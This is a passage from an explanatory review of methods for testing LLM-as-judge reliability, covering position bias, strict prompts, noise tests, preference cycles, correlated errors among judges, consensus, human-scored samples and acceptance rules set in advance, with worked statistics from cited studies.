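Llama and the smaller Qwen model both picked a winner in at least 99% of their comparisons, but for different reasons. Llama's choices depended almost entirely on the order of the answers, an effect that a user can cancel by running each comparison in both orders. The smaller Qwen model picked the same answer in both orders for nearly half of its pairs, so reversing the order cannot remove that preference. The preference may not be an error, since one wording could be better in a way that the checklist doesn't cover.

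On the same 60 pairs, a stricter prompt cut the larger Qwen model's rate of picking a winner from 26% to zero. But the model's sensitivity to a difference of one required element also fell, from 94% to 50%, because it declared ties on many pairs that did differ. The main test shows the same trade-off in more detail.

| Judge | Prompt | Correct | Tie | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | Neutral | 168 | 1 | 35 |
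| Qwen2.5 32B | Strict | 120 | 67 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | Neutral | 178 | 3 | 23 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | Strict | 162 | 14 | 28 |

*Verdicts on 204 comparisons between a preferred and a rejected answer, from Usami and colleagues. One strict reply from Qwen2.5 was unusable.*

For Qwen2.5, the strict prompt removed 19 wrong choices and 48 correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a tie. If a wrong choice or an unusable reply has a penalty of 1 and a tie has a penalty of t, the neutral prompt's total is 35 + t and the strict prompt's is 17 + 67t, so the strict prompt is better only if t is below about 0.27. For Qwen3.6, the strict prompt produced more ties and more wrong choices, so it was worse whatever the penalty for a tie.

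A strict prompt could raise the judge's threshold, meaning the amount of evidence it needs to name a winner, or it could make the judge worse at detecting differences. The first version of the study claimed that only the threshold had moved, but the revised version withdraws this claim because results from two prompts cannot settle the question. Other evidence makes a shift in the threshold plausible. *Represented but misread* (2026) used signal detection theory, which estimates a model's threshold separately from its ability to tell cases apart. Prompts designed to favour one response reliably shifted the threshold in all 14 comparisons where both could move freely, but reliably shifted the ability in only three.

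The strict prompt barely reduced accuracy when the differences were clear-cut. In a further test, three other judges compared short programs that the researchers had checked on every permitted input. The strict prompt lowered the judges' accuracy in picking a correct program over a faulty one by at most about one percentage point. The judges also declared a tie every time they compared two correct programs written in different ways.

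A judge can pass overall but do poorly on one type of task. Another judge, Qwen3.5 35B, compared answers to 485 further tasks and passed both tests under both prompts. It showed no false preferences between clones and chose the preferred answer in 86% of comparisons under the neutral prompt and 80% under the strict one. But 77 of the tasks tested whether an answer followed precise instructions, such as a required format. On those, it chose the preferred answer only 59% of the time under the neutral prompt and 38% under the strict one, compared with 88% under the strict prompt on all the other tasks combined. The overall results would have misled anyone who planned to use this judge to check whether answers follow instructions.

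### Adding noise until performance falls

Clones and matched pairs take effort to prepare. Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, propose a cheaper test that damages the input by increasing amounts and checks whether the model does worse. The tester measures accuracy several times at each noise level and fits a straight line:

accuracy = starting level + slope × noise + error

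The model passes if the slope is below zero by more than chance would explain, at the 5% level.

They tested GPT-5-mini with five repeats per level. The noise was dropped words, swapped letters and typing errors in text, and random amounts added to the numbers in tables.

| Task | Datasets where performance fell significantly |
|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment of a text | 4 of 4 |
| Predicting a category from a table | 49 of 138 |
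| Predicting a number from a table | 5 of 21 |

Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest that, where noise did not reduce performance, the model may have relied on shortcuts or memorised data. It may also have been guessing already, with no accuracy to lose, or the noise may have missed the columns that matter. Khomiakov and Frellsen also report that median accuracy on clean data was lower for the datasets where performance did not fall, at 62% against 69%. The 95% interval for that difference runs from −4 to +19 percentage points, so there may be no real difference.

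The experiment measured accuracy at predicting known labels, so it needed correct answers. A tester without them can track the judge's scores instead. *LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection* (2026) does this for a judge that assesses how well software has outlined power lines in drone images. The study degrades the images in steps and calculates the rank correlation between the severity of the degradation and the drop in the average score.

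A downward trend shows that a judge responds to damage, but not that its scores are correct. A program that only counted spelling mistakes would pass a test that adds typing errors. The judge in the running example would also pass, because its average score falls from 8.5 to 8, 7.5, 7 and 5 as elements are removed from the answer. That is a perfect rank correlation, although the last answer deserves a 2. *Litmus* (2026), which describes a system for designing evaluation metrics, therefore reports a metric's response to damage separately from how well it tracks quality on real outputs. The noise test is most useful for rejecting judges, provided the damage is severe enough to lower the quality of the work beyond doubt.

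### Reversing the order of a pair

Some tests look for verdicts that cannot all be right, so they don't need a constructed difference in quality. If a judge prefers A to B when A comes first, and B to A when B comes first, one of the two verdicts must be wrong.

Gondara and colleagues use a simple calculation to separate the two influences on such verdicts. They convert each verdict to a number from +2 (the first answer is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). A preference for an answer's content changes sign when the order is reversed, while a preference for a position does not:

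content preference = (first verdict − reversed verdict) / 2

position effect = (first verdict + reversed verdict) / 2

If a judge gives +2 and then a tie (0) after the swap, the content preference is 1 and the position effect is 1. The calculation assumes that the five verdicts are evenly spaced. For two of the three judges in the study, the position effect was small and the content preference tracked quality. The third judge's verdicts depended mostly on position.

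The strength of position effects varies widely between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) compared three judges on pairs of news summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position in both orders for 794 pairs and the first position in both orders for only one. DeepSeek V4 Flash chose the second position in both orders for 68 pairs and the first for 38.

The preferred position can also depend on the prompt's layout. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. When the judges had to choose a winner, reversing the order changed the preferred summary in 24% to 53% of pairs. With the article above the summaries, DeepSeek V3.1 chose the first position in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second for 1%. With the article below them, the figures were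 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

Offering a tie made verdicts less consistent in six of the eight combinations, partly because judges often declared a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. DeepSeek almost never declared a tie, yet its inconsistency with the article first rose from 53% to 70%. When the judges scored each criterion separately, adding both a tie option and a written analysis before the verdict cut inconsistency by 44% to 65%. As with the strict prompt, however, the judges became more consistent partly by picking a winner less often. They named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons and declared two ties in most of the others.

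Random variation can also change a verdict, so a tester measuring position effects should compare the reversal rate with how often the verdict changes between identical repeats.

### Preferences that go in a circle

If a judge prefers A to B and B to C, it should also prefer A to C, a property called transitivity. If it instead prefers C to A, its preferences form a cycle, and no ranking of the three items is consistent with all three preferences.

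Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, looked for cycles among eight summaries of each of 30 news articles. Four judges compared every pair on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance, with no ties allowed. Depending on the judge and criterion, only 0.8% to 4.1% of the groups of three summaries formed a cycle, but 33% to 67% of the articles had at least one.

Eight summaries form 56 groups of three, so even a low rate of cycles will affect many articles. On coherence, an average of 0.8% of Llama 3.1 70B's groups formed cycles. If each group independently had that chance of forming a cycle, about 36% of articles (1 − 0.992⁵⁶) would have at least one, close to the 33% the study found. Mistral Small's average rate on the same criterion was 4.1%, for which the same calculation gives 90%. Only 50% of articles had a cycle, so its cycles were concentrated in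 particular articles. In the worst one, 30% of the groups formed cycles, slightly more than the 25% that random verdicts would produce.

Gupta and Kumar do not report reversing the order of the summaries, so position effects may have caused some of the cycles. Zarei and colleagues counted only groups in which the judge chose the same winner in both orders for all three pairs, and found cycles in at most 1.7% of them. This filter removed more than half of the groups, probably including many of the hardest.

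In the second half of their study, Gupta and Kumar used conformal prediction to put a range around each of the judge's 1-to-5 scores. They compared half of the scores with human ratings, found the margin that covered at least 90% of the errors, and applied it to the other half. For fluency and factual consistency, the average range included 4.5 to 5 of the five possible scores, so it ruled out almost none of them. For relevance, it included about three.

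They recommend using the width of the range to decide which individual scores to trust, because wider ranges went with larger errors (a correlation of 0.58). But within each criterion, the correlation was only between −0.01 and 0.34. The method gives every score from a judge on one criterion the same margin, so the width varies only when the end of the scale cuts the range short. With a margin of two points, a score of 3 has a range of 1 to 5, while a score of 5 has a range of 3 to 5. The width therefore adds no information about an individual summary beyond the score itself. Unlike the search for cycles, this method also needs human ratings.

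### SAGE and the case against coherence tests

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, combined order reversal and transitivity in a test called SAGE, which uses no human labels. For each of 650 questions, judges compare all 15 pairs of six answers in both orders. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy version, while one model wrote all six in the hard version.

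The first measure is the share of pairs where the two orders give incompatible verdicts. The second is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking that allows ties.

| Judge | Incompatible pairs, easy | Incompatible pairs, hard | Changes needed, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14% | 44% | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 57% | 8.9 |

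*Three of the 13 judges tested by Feng and colleagues. The last column is an average per question.*

According to the study's abstract, both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but the detailed results for GPT-5 Chat are much worse.

The second measure mostly repeats the first. Gemini gave incompatible verdicts on 25% of the 15 pairs in each hard question, or 3.75 pairs on average. Each of these pairs needs at least one change, so they account for at least 3.75 of the 4.1 changes, and cycles account for at most 0.35.

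Feng and colleagues also tested 20 graduate students, whose verdicts were incompatible on 15% of easy pairs and 33% of hard ones. A different person judged each order, so these figures include disagreement between people and cannot be compared fairly with the models' figures.

They argue that SAGE can stand in for a test of accuracy. If a correct ranking exists, a judge must have made at least as many errors as the number of changes needed to make its verdicts coherent. Across the 13 judges, the SAGE measures also correlated at 0.79 to 0.89 with error rates on two benchmarks that have recorded answers. But this is only a minimum number of errors, and a judge that declared every pair a tie would score perfectly on both measures.

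Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, object that coherence tests give too much weight to pairs of nearly equal quality. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into a ranking, the chance that A beats B is:

1 / (1 + exp(−(quality of A − quality of B)))

When two items differ by 0.2, the better one wins 55% of the time, so changes of verdict are normal and hardly affect the ranking. When they differ by 3, the better one wins 95% of the time, so a wrong verdict is strong evidence of a fault.

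One study tested six judges on 200 school texts and 200 student essays that people had already rated. It measured how often each judge kept its verdict when the order of a pair was reversed, and how well the judge's ranking matched the human one. The correlation between these two measures was 0.56 for all pairs, 0.25 for the quarter of pairs closest in quality and 0.90 for the quarter furthest apart. Only the 0.90 correlation was statistically significant, but 12 data points are too few to rule out a moderate relationship for the others. On school texts, the small model Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs and GPT-5.4 nano on 78%, yet their rankings matched the human one about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69.

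Brocai and Becker used human ratings to identify pairs that were far apart in quality. A quality ladder provides the same information without human ratings, so a tester can report consistency and sensitivity separately for each gap. A rough ranking of varied essays requires a judge that is dependable on wide gaps, but choosing the best of several answers from one model requires a judge that can also separate answers of similar quality. Brocai and Becker accept that this is also true for comparing chatbots of similar ability.

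## Consistent scores that are wrong

Independent errors seldom coincide, so if errors are independent, scores that match across repeated runs of one judge, or across several judges, are probably right. Evaluators often treat agreement as a sign of correctness without stating this assumption. When the runs or judges share an error, their scores agree but are wrong.

Suppose nine judges each give the right pass-or-fail verdict on 80% of answers. If they err independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Now suppose instead that 20 answers in every 100 contain a plausible false claim that all nine judges believe, and that the judges make no other mistakes. Each judge is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is now right only 80% of the time too. Every vote is unanimous, and repeating the requests returns the same verdicts, even on the 20 answers the judges get wrong.

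### How often judges make the same mistake

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how far language model judges are from independence. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and the majority label counted as correct. A simulation of independent judges with the same error rates predicted that the panel's majority would be right about 94% of the time. The actual majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while the simulation predicted fewer than one such item.

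A formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation between the judges' errors into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9/4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Asking the judges to reason before answering lowered the figure to 1.9.

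Unanimous verdicts were right more often than split ones (90.9% against 63.1%), so agreement was informative. But 9.1% of unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if the judges had been independent. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the panel had only 2.0 effective votes on RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is labeled as better.

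### Stability, agreement and position bias

*Reliability without Validity* tested 21 judges on three benchmarks, in about 541,000 judgments at temperature 0. MT-Bench and RewardBench record which answer is preferred, while JudgeBench records which is objectively correct. For 17 of the judges, the study also measured stability over three to five repeats and how often reversing the answer order changed the verdict.

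| Judge | Stability over repeats | Verdicts changed by reversing the order | Agreement with the correct labels (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 37% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 2% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.896 | 38% | 0.33 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.878 | 16% | 0.72 |

*Five of the 17 judges on JudgeBench, from* Reliability without Validity. *Stability is Krippendorff's alpha.*

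The three most stable judges included the two most accurate and one of the least accurate. Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdict when the request stayed the same, but changed it on more than a third of items when the answers were swapped. Across all 17 judges, the correlation between stability and kappa on this benchmark was only about 0.3.

Cohen's kappa, in the last column, corrects for chance agreement between two raters, much as Krippendorff's alpha does:

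kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To calculate chance agreement, a tester multiplies the share of items that one rater gives a label by the share that the other rater gives it, then adds up the products for all the labels. On RewardBench, the researchers randomised which answer came first, so the better answer was in each position about half the time. A judge that guessed would be right on about 50% of items. GPT-5.4 agreed with the recorded labels on 94.0% of items, so its kappa is (0.94 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.88, which means it made 88% of the possible improvement on guessing.

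Raw agreement was 6 to 21 points higher than kappa on RewardBench and 34 to 41 points higher on MT-Bench. Chance agreement is too small to explain the MT-Bench gap, although the study attributes the gap to it. With three equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, but the study reports about 0.48. Its agreement figures exclude comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them, so disagreement over ties probably accounts for much of the gap.

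Small judges that run on a user's own computer can also give stable but inaccurate scores. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B score 300 short answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Nine people scored the same answers.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with three identical scores | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
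| Average difference from the human score | +23 | +10 |

*From Tiwari.*

The judge with the more consistent scores was less accurate. The two judges' scores correlated more closely with each other (0.53) than with the human scores, and both judges scored more generously than the human raters. On the mathematics questions, Llama's scores had almost no correlation with the human scores (0.03), though that figure is based on 60 answers. A small version of GPT-2, an early model, wrote all the answers, so the results may not apply to better answers. The human raters also agreed unusually closely, with an average correlation of 0.97 between pairs, far above the figures for university examiners.

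A judge can repeat the same verdict but give different reasons for it. In Shergadwala (2026), *The Stability Trap*, four judges checked whether workplace documents followed instructions, such as a word limit. They repeated more than 99% of their verdicts, but on some counting questions only about 19% of runs gave the most common justification, because the judges reported different word counts. The verdicts may have been right, since a text of 150 words is under a limit of 200 whether the judge counts 148 or 155. But a judge that cannot count reliably may give the wrong verdict on a text close to the limit.

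### Clearer rubrics and human agreement

Disagreement among judges might mean that the rubric is unclear. If so, a tester could find its disputed passages without human scores, rewrite them and get a better judge. Han and Kim tested this idea in *Agreement Without Alignment* in October 2026, with hypotheses and analyses they had fixed in advance.

The study used news summaries (SummEval), medical conversations (HealthBench) and chatbot dialogues (USR), all with existing human ratings. Claude Opus 5.5 split the SummEval and USR rubrics into small criteria. HealthBench's criteria were already separate. Five judges from three companies then applied each criterion to a development set. Claude rewrote the 23 criteria that caused the most disagreement, using the disputed items and the judges' reasons but no human labels. As a control, it rewrote 23 other criteria in the same way. The judges then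 scored the remaining items under each version of the rubric. This and the study's other comparisons took 129,770 requests.

| Dataset | Change in agreement among judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

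*Disputed criteria rewritten, compared with the original rubric, with 95% intervals, from Han and Kim. Agreement among judges is Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement with people is a rank correlation for SummEval and USR, and macro F1, which weights both verdicts equally, for HealthBench.*

Only the increase in agreement among judges on SummEval met the study's criteria for an effect. The HealthBench decrease was not significant after correcting for nine comparisons. On SummEval, alpha was also 0.074 higher than with the control rewrites, so choosing the disputed criteria mattered. But agreement with people was slightly lower than with the control rewrites on all three datasets, although chance could explain each difference.

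A likely reason is that an unclear criterion has several possible readings, and the judges' disagreement does not show which one the human raters used. A rewrite based on the wrong reading can lead all the judges to agree on it. The experiment doesn't rule out that clarification sometimes helps judges agree with people, because three of the five judges came from the same family as the editor and the HealthBench rewrites affected only 15% of the items tested.

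Han and Kim also found a shared error while checking their judges. One HealthBench criterion fails any answer that asks the user follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, which come from different companies, both passed an answer that consisted only of such questions. Haiku correctly identified the failure in its explanation but still passed the answer.

### When consensus can stand in for human scores

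The case for consensus is that combining different judges' scores partly cancels out their different biases. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method based on this idea. Ten models answered the same questions and judged one another's answers in pairs. The method turned these verdicts into Elo ratings, which are used in chess and rise with each win. A small neural network learned to adjust how much each verdict counted, to move every judge's ratings towards the average of all ten.

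The training used no human labels. On 100 new questions, the method cut the spread between judges' ratings by 63%, and the average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. The simple average of the judges' original ratings had a higher correlation, 0.89. These figures concern the ratings of ten models over many questions, so they don't show that a consensus score for a single answer is accurate.

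Consensus worked here partly because the main bias differed between judges, with some models overrating their own answers and others underrating them. Suppose three judges' errors on an item are +3, +1 and −1. If each judge moves to the average, its error becomes +1, and the total size of the errors falls from 5 to 3. But if the errors are +3, +2 and +1, the average error is +2 and the total stays at 6. Zhang and colleagues accept that their method could reinforce a bias that most judges share.

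One of their own experiments withheld information that normally helps the network discount self-preference, namely how closely each answer resembles the judge's own. The judges then agreed slightly more, but their average correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, below the 0.65 the judges had started with. Anyone choosing between the two versions by agreement among judges would have picked the worse one.

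The type of criterion also matters. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages.

| Criterion | Between judges | Between people | Between judges and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Made-up content | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Meets the task's checkable requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

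*Average correlations between pairs of raters, from Mukherjee and colleagues.*

On the first two criteria, the judges agreed with each other about as well as people did, but their shared judgments only partly matched what people valued. On the checkable criterion, their agreement with people reached 88% of the human level.

A panel can also make sense when nobody knows which judge is best. Kohli's nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, so the panel, at 72.0%, did better than a randomly picked judge would on average. Consensus is most useful for ranking systems over many items, on checkable criteria, with judges whose biases differ. A tester needs some human scores to confirm that the biases differ.

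### Items without one correct score

Sometimes competent people disagree because more than one score is reasonable. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ratings of 400 commit messages, short notes describing a change to a program. Six people had rated each message from 0 to 4 on how well it described the change and how well it explained the reason for it. All six gave the same score on only 8.5% of messages for the description and 21% for the reason. On nearly half of the messages, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart.

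Researchers usually treat the median or average rating as the correct score. This can overstate how well a judge does compared with people, because an average varies less than one person's rating. In the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, the judges' scores on the checkable criterion had a correlation of 0.42 with individual raters but 0.52 with the average of all three. He and colleagues therefore compared each person with the median of the other raters. By that standard, the best judges from three earlier studies all agreed less well than people did overall.

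Forcing raters to choose one answer can also hide agreement. Suppose a person and a judge would each accept both "toxic" and "not toxic" as reasonable labels for a comment. If the person picks "toxic" and the judge picks "not toxic", they appear to disagree even though they would accept the same labels. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, propose asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. In their experiment with five commercial models on toxic comments, the judge selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers.

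For such items, which have no single correct score, calibration can mean predicting how qualified people's scores would be distributed. If 60% of examiners would give an essay a 6 and 40% would give it an 8, a calibrated judge reports those probabilities. A judge that reports only the average, 6.8, omits the disagreement, and one that gives a 6 a probability of 100% is overconfident even though it matches the majority. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) recommends measures that penalise any departure from the full distribution of human labels.

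A judge's uncertainty is not enough to estimate that distribution. A judge may report a 50% probability of harm because it predicts that people would be evenly split, or because it can't predict what they would say. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) separates the two cases because more expert labels can reduce the judge's uncertainty about what experts would say, but can't remove real disagreement among them.

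### What a small human-scored sample adds

Human scores for a random sample of the real items can reveal errors that all the judges share. A tester can also use them to estimate a judge's average error and subtract it, as in the correction with anchor essays. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this correction, called prediction-powered inference, to a judge's average score over many items.

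Suppose a judge gives 1,000 answers an average score of 7.2, and people score a random 25 of them. If the judge's scores for those 25 are 1.1 points higher on average, the corrected average is 6.1. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is about 1.5/√25, or 0.3, so the margin of error is about 0.6 points. The 1.1-point difference is larger than this margin, which is enough to show that the judge is lenient by the human raters' standards. Samples of this size are realistic. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) uses 25 human labels in a worked comparison of three models with 80 items each.

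The judge's scores make the estimate more precise only if the differences between the judge's scores and the human scores vary less than the human scores do. If the human scores in the example have a standard deviation of 2, their average alone has a standard error of 0.4, so using the judge helps. With a worse judge, whose differences have a standard deviation of 2.5, the standard error would be 0.5, and the tester would do better to use the human scores alone.

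*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) found that calibrating judges against workers' ratings removed nearly all of the average bias, but combining the judges' scores with those ratings was typically no more precise than using the ratings alone. The calibration also had to match the intended use. Scores calibrated to predict the average rating misestimated the share of items rated 7 or higher by a median of 10.7 percentage points. Calibrating directly for that share cut the overall error to 0.1 points or less.

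If several people score each item in the sample, the tester also learns how closely people agree. A judge that differs from one person by a point may be wrong, or may differ no more than a second person would.

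## Why the test should come before the scores are used

The case for testing a judge first rests on four claims:

1. People make decisions based on the scores.
2. Each fault harms some decisions and leaves others intact.
3. Finding a fault costs less before anyone uses the scores than afterwards.
4. A tester who sets the acceptance rule after seeing the results can pick a rule that the judge passes.

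Schools, leaderboards and AI developers already act on judge scores, so the argument depends on the remaining claims.

### Which faults harm which decisions

Suppose three essays deserve 4, 6 and 8, and a judge gives them 5, 7 and 9. The ranking is correct, and so is the choice of the best essay. But if the pass mark is 7, the essay that deserves a 6 wrongly passes.

| Fault | Decisions it harms | What it leaves intact |
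|---|---|---|
| Instability | Pass or fail near the pass mark; picking the best of several answers | Averages over many items |
| Clustering | Picking the best of several answers; training, which needs differences between scores | Pass or fail, if tied items belong on the same side of the pass mark |
| Constant offset | Pass or fail; comparisons with another judge's scores | Rankings, picking the best answer, and trends scored by one unchanged judge |
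| Compression | Pass or fail; the apparent size of an improvement | The order of individual items, if the noise is small |
| Preference for an irrelevant feature, such as length | Rankings, picking the best answer, training | Comparisons between items that are alike in that feature |
| Change in the judge | Trends over time; a fixed pass mark | Rankings of items that one version scored |

*An offset leaves rankings intact only if the scores do not run into the end of the scale.*

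A single statistic can hide the fault that matters. In Landesberg's study, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, because some prompts led to better answers from every chatbot. Knowing which prompts got good answers does not help in choosing among four answers to one prompt, which helps explain why GPT-5 was so poor at picking the best one.

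Testing the actual decision also suggested a remedy, which is to compare answers directly instead of scoring them separately. When the task was to pick the better of two answers, separate scores achieved 21% of the possible improvement and direct comparison achieved 61%. Some very easy pairs raised both figures, but the two methods judged the same pairs.

### A judge that steers revisions

A judge must meet a higher standard when its scores guide repeated changes to a piece of work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* tested this with 476 tables from financial reports and 272 from other documents. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted an image of each table into web page code. The same model then judged the result, scoring it from 0 to 100 and listing errors, and used the list to write a new version. Seven revisions produced eight versions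 of each table. A program rated each version's similarity to the correct table from 0 to 1, and the model did not see these ratings in either role.

In a stability check, the judge scored all eight versions of 39 tables three times at temperature 0. The three scores agreed for 214 of the 312 versions, or 68.6%. But the same version or versions came top in all three rounds for only 16 of the 39 tables, or 41%, because a change in one of the eight scores can change the winner.

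On the financial tables, the revisions made the work worse, and average similarity fell from 0.792 for the first version to 0.772 for the last. Picking the version with the highest judge score, and the earliest one in a tie, gave 0.786. Always picking the best version would have given 0.810, so choosing by score missed some better versions. Keeping the first version, which requires no judge, beat every method of choosing by judge scores. On the other documents, choosing by judge scores gained 0.007 out of a possible 0.026.

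The judge's comments did not cause the decline. In a control run on 99 of the financial tables, the model revised its work without the comments, and the average fell by the same amount. Some of the judge's apparent errors were differences of convention. For example, it often recommended stretching a section label across the whole table, while the benchmark's correct version keeps the label in one cell. No people rated the tables, so the results show only that the judge was a poor guide to the benchmark's standard.

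Choosing the highest score is riskier than averaging because it favours items that the judge happened to overrate. If eight versions are equally good and the judge's noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will be about 1.4 points too high on average. Errors that the judge repeats can do more damage, since each round of revision or training can move the work further towards whatever the judge overrates. A judge that is good enough to compare two chatbots across 1,000 answers may therefore be unfit to choose between versions of one answer.

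### The cost of finding out late

If a university discovers a fault after releasing its marks, it has to re-mark the essays and change published grades. A developer who has trained a model on faulty scores may have to train it again. Testing first saves less work for a leaderboard operator, who can store the answers and score them again with a better judge.

Skipping the test to pay for more human scores would save little, since judge calls cost less than half a cent each in Sunkavalli's essay audit. By comparison, the non-experts in the pilot by Dev and colleagues took about five hours to grade 47 essays. Human scores also cannot replace repeated judge scores. If the judge scores each item only once, a comparison with human scores cannot separate the judge's noise from its lasting errors, which need different remedies.

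The objection is stronger for small jobs. Writing good constructed items takes skilled people several hours, and if there are only 100 essays to mark, they should probably mark the essays themselves.

### Rules chosen after the results

The table recognition study shows how much the choice of rule can matter. It simulated a policy that accepted a revision only if its score beat the current version's by a set margin, and it tried six margins. With a margin of 20 points, the policy achieved 45% of the possible gain on the mixed documents, but on the financial tables it did slightly worse than keeping the first version. Someone free to choose the margin and dataset after seeing the results could have reported a success. The study calls the gain exploratory for this reason.

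The more rules a tester can try, the more likely a bad judge is to pass at least one of them. If a bad judge has a 5% chance of passing each of six independent rules, its chance of passing at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

A rule set in advance may still be impossible to meet, as Zhu and Zhang found in the Sheffield audit.

### Pilot, simulate, then fix the rule

Zhu and Zhang recommend three steps, starting with a pilot that measures the judge's noise and the differences the judge will have to detect. If the differences are much smaller than the noise, the tester needs different items, more repeats or another judge.

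The tester then simulates the acceptance rule on an imaginary good judge and an imaginary bad one. Zhu and Zhang suggest that the rule should pass the good judge at least 90% of the time and the bad one at most 10% of the time. The tester fixes the rule and runs the main test only after this check.

Suppose a good pairwise judge picks a winner between exact clones 1% of the time, and a bad one 10% of the time. The table compares three possible rules.

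| Rule | Good judge passes | Bad judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| At most one failure in 20 items | 98% | 39% |
| No failures in 40 items | 67% | 1% |
| At most one failure in 40 items | 94% | 8% |

Only the last rule meets both limits. The first is too easy, and the second rejects a third of good judges.

Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot of about 2% of their calls would have exposed both unreachable pass marks. They base this on a later run of 1,000 calls, whereas the original project attempted 52,988. The later run cost about 3 yuan, less than half a US dollar. The original calls cost only about 31 yuan, so a pilot would mainly have saved the researchers' time. The estimate benefits from hindsight, because they already knew what to measure by the later run.

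A pilot should include several kinds of flaw as well as several sizes. In another follow-up, Zhu and Zhang gave their judge correct solutions to arithmetic problems alongside copies with planted errors. It ranked the correct solution above a faulty one 76% to 99% of the time, depending on the size of the error. Larger errors looked easier to detect overall, but not within four of the five kinds of error. For one kind, the judge put the correct solution first in only a third of 36 comparisons with the largest errors. A pilot that used a single kind of error could have been very misleading about what this judge can detect.

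### An order for the tests

Usami and colleagues argue that choosing a judge requires separate evidence of valid output, sound behaviour on clones and usefulness for the task. The order below adds the other tests. It starts with tests that take little effort and where a failure would make later results hard to interpret, and it ends with human scoring.

| Test | What the tester does | Stop if | Basis for the limit |
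|---|---|---|---|
| Valid output | Counts replies that the parser cannot read | More than 1% are unusable | Convention |
| Repeats | Scores 30 real items five times each | The margin of error, after as many repeats as the user can afford, exceeds the difference that matters | The intended use |
| Clones, for pairwise judges | Compares at least 59 items with exact copies | The upper bound on false preferences is above 5% | Convention |
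| Quality ladder | Scores ladders for about 20 different tasks | The lower bound on sensitivity is below 75% at the gap that matters | Convention |
| Score distribution | Reuses the ladder scores | More than half of the scores have the same value | Convention |
| Offset | Reuses the ladder scores | The average error near the pass mark is more than the user can accept | The intended use |
| Human-scored sample | Has people score at least 25 randomly chosen real items | The judge's errors are too large, or another available method does better | The intended use |

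*The limits for valid output, clones and sensitivity follow Usami and colleagues. The limit on the score distribution follows Zhang and Yang. The numbers of items are starting points, and a pilot may show that more are needed.*

With five answers per ladder and four repeats, the whole sequence takes about 600 judge calls. These calls would cost about $2.50 at the average price in Sunkavalli's audit. The tester can skip the offset test if they will use the scores only to rank items.

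The check for valid output should cover how the program handles a reply it cannot read. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* counts this fallback as part of a judge's reliability. For example, a program that recorded a 5 for every unreadable reply would create a cluster of 5s that the judge model never gave.

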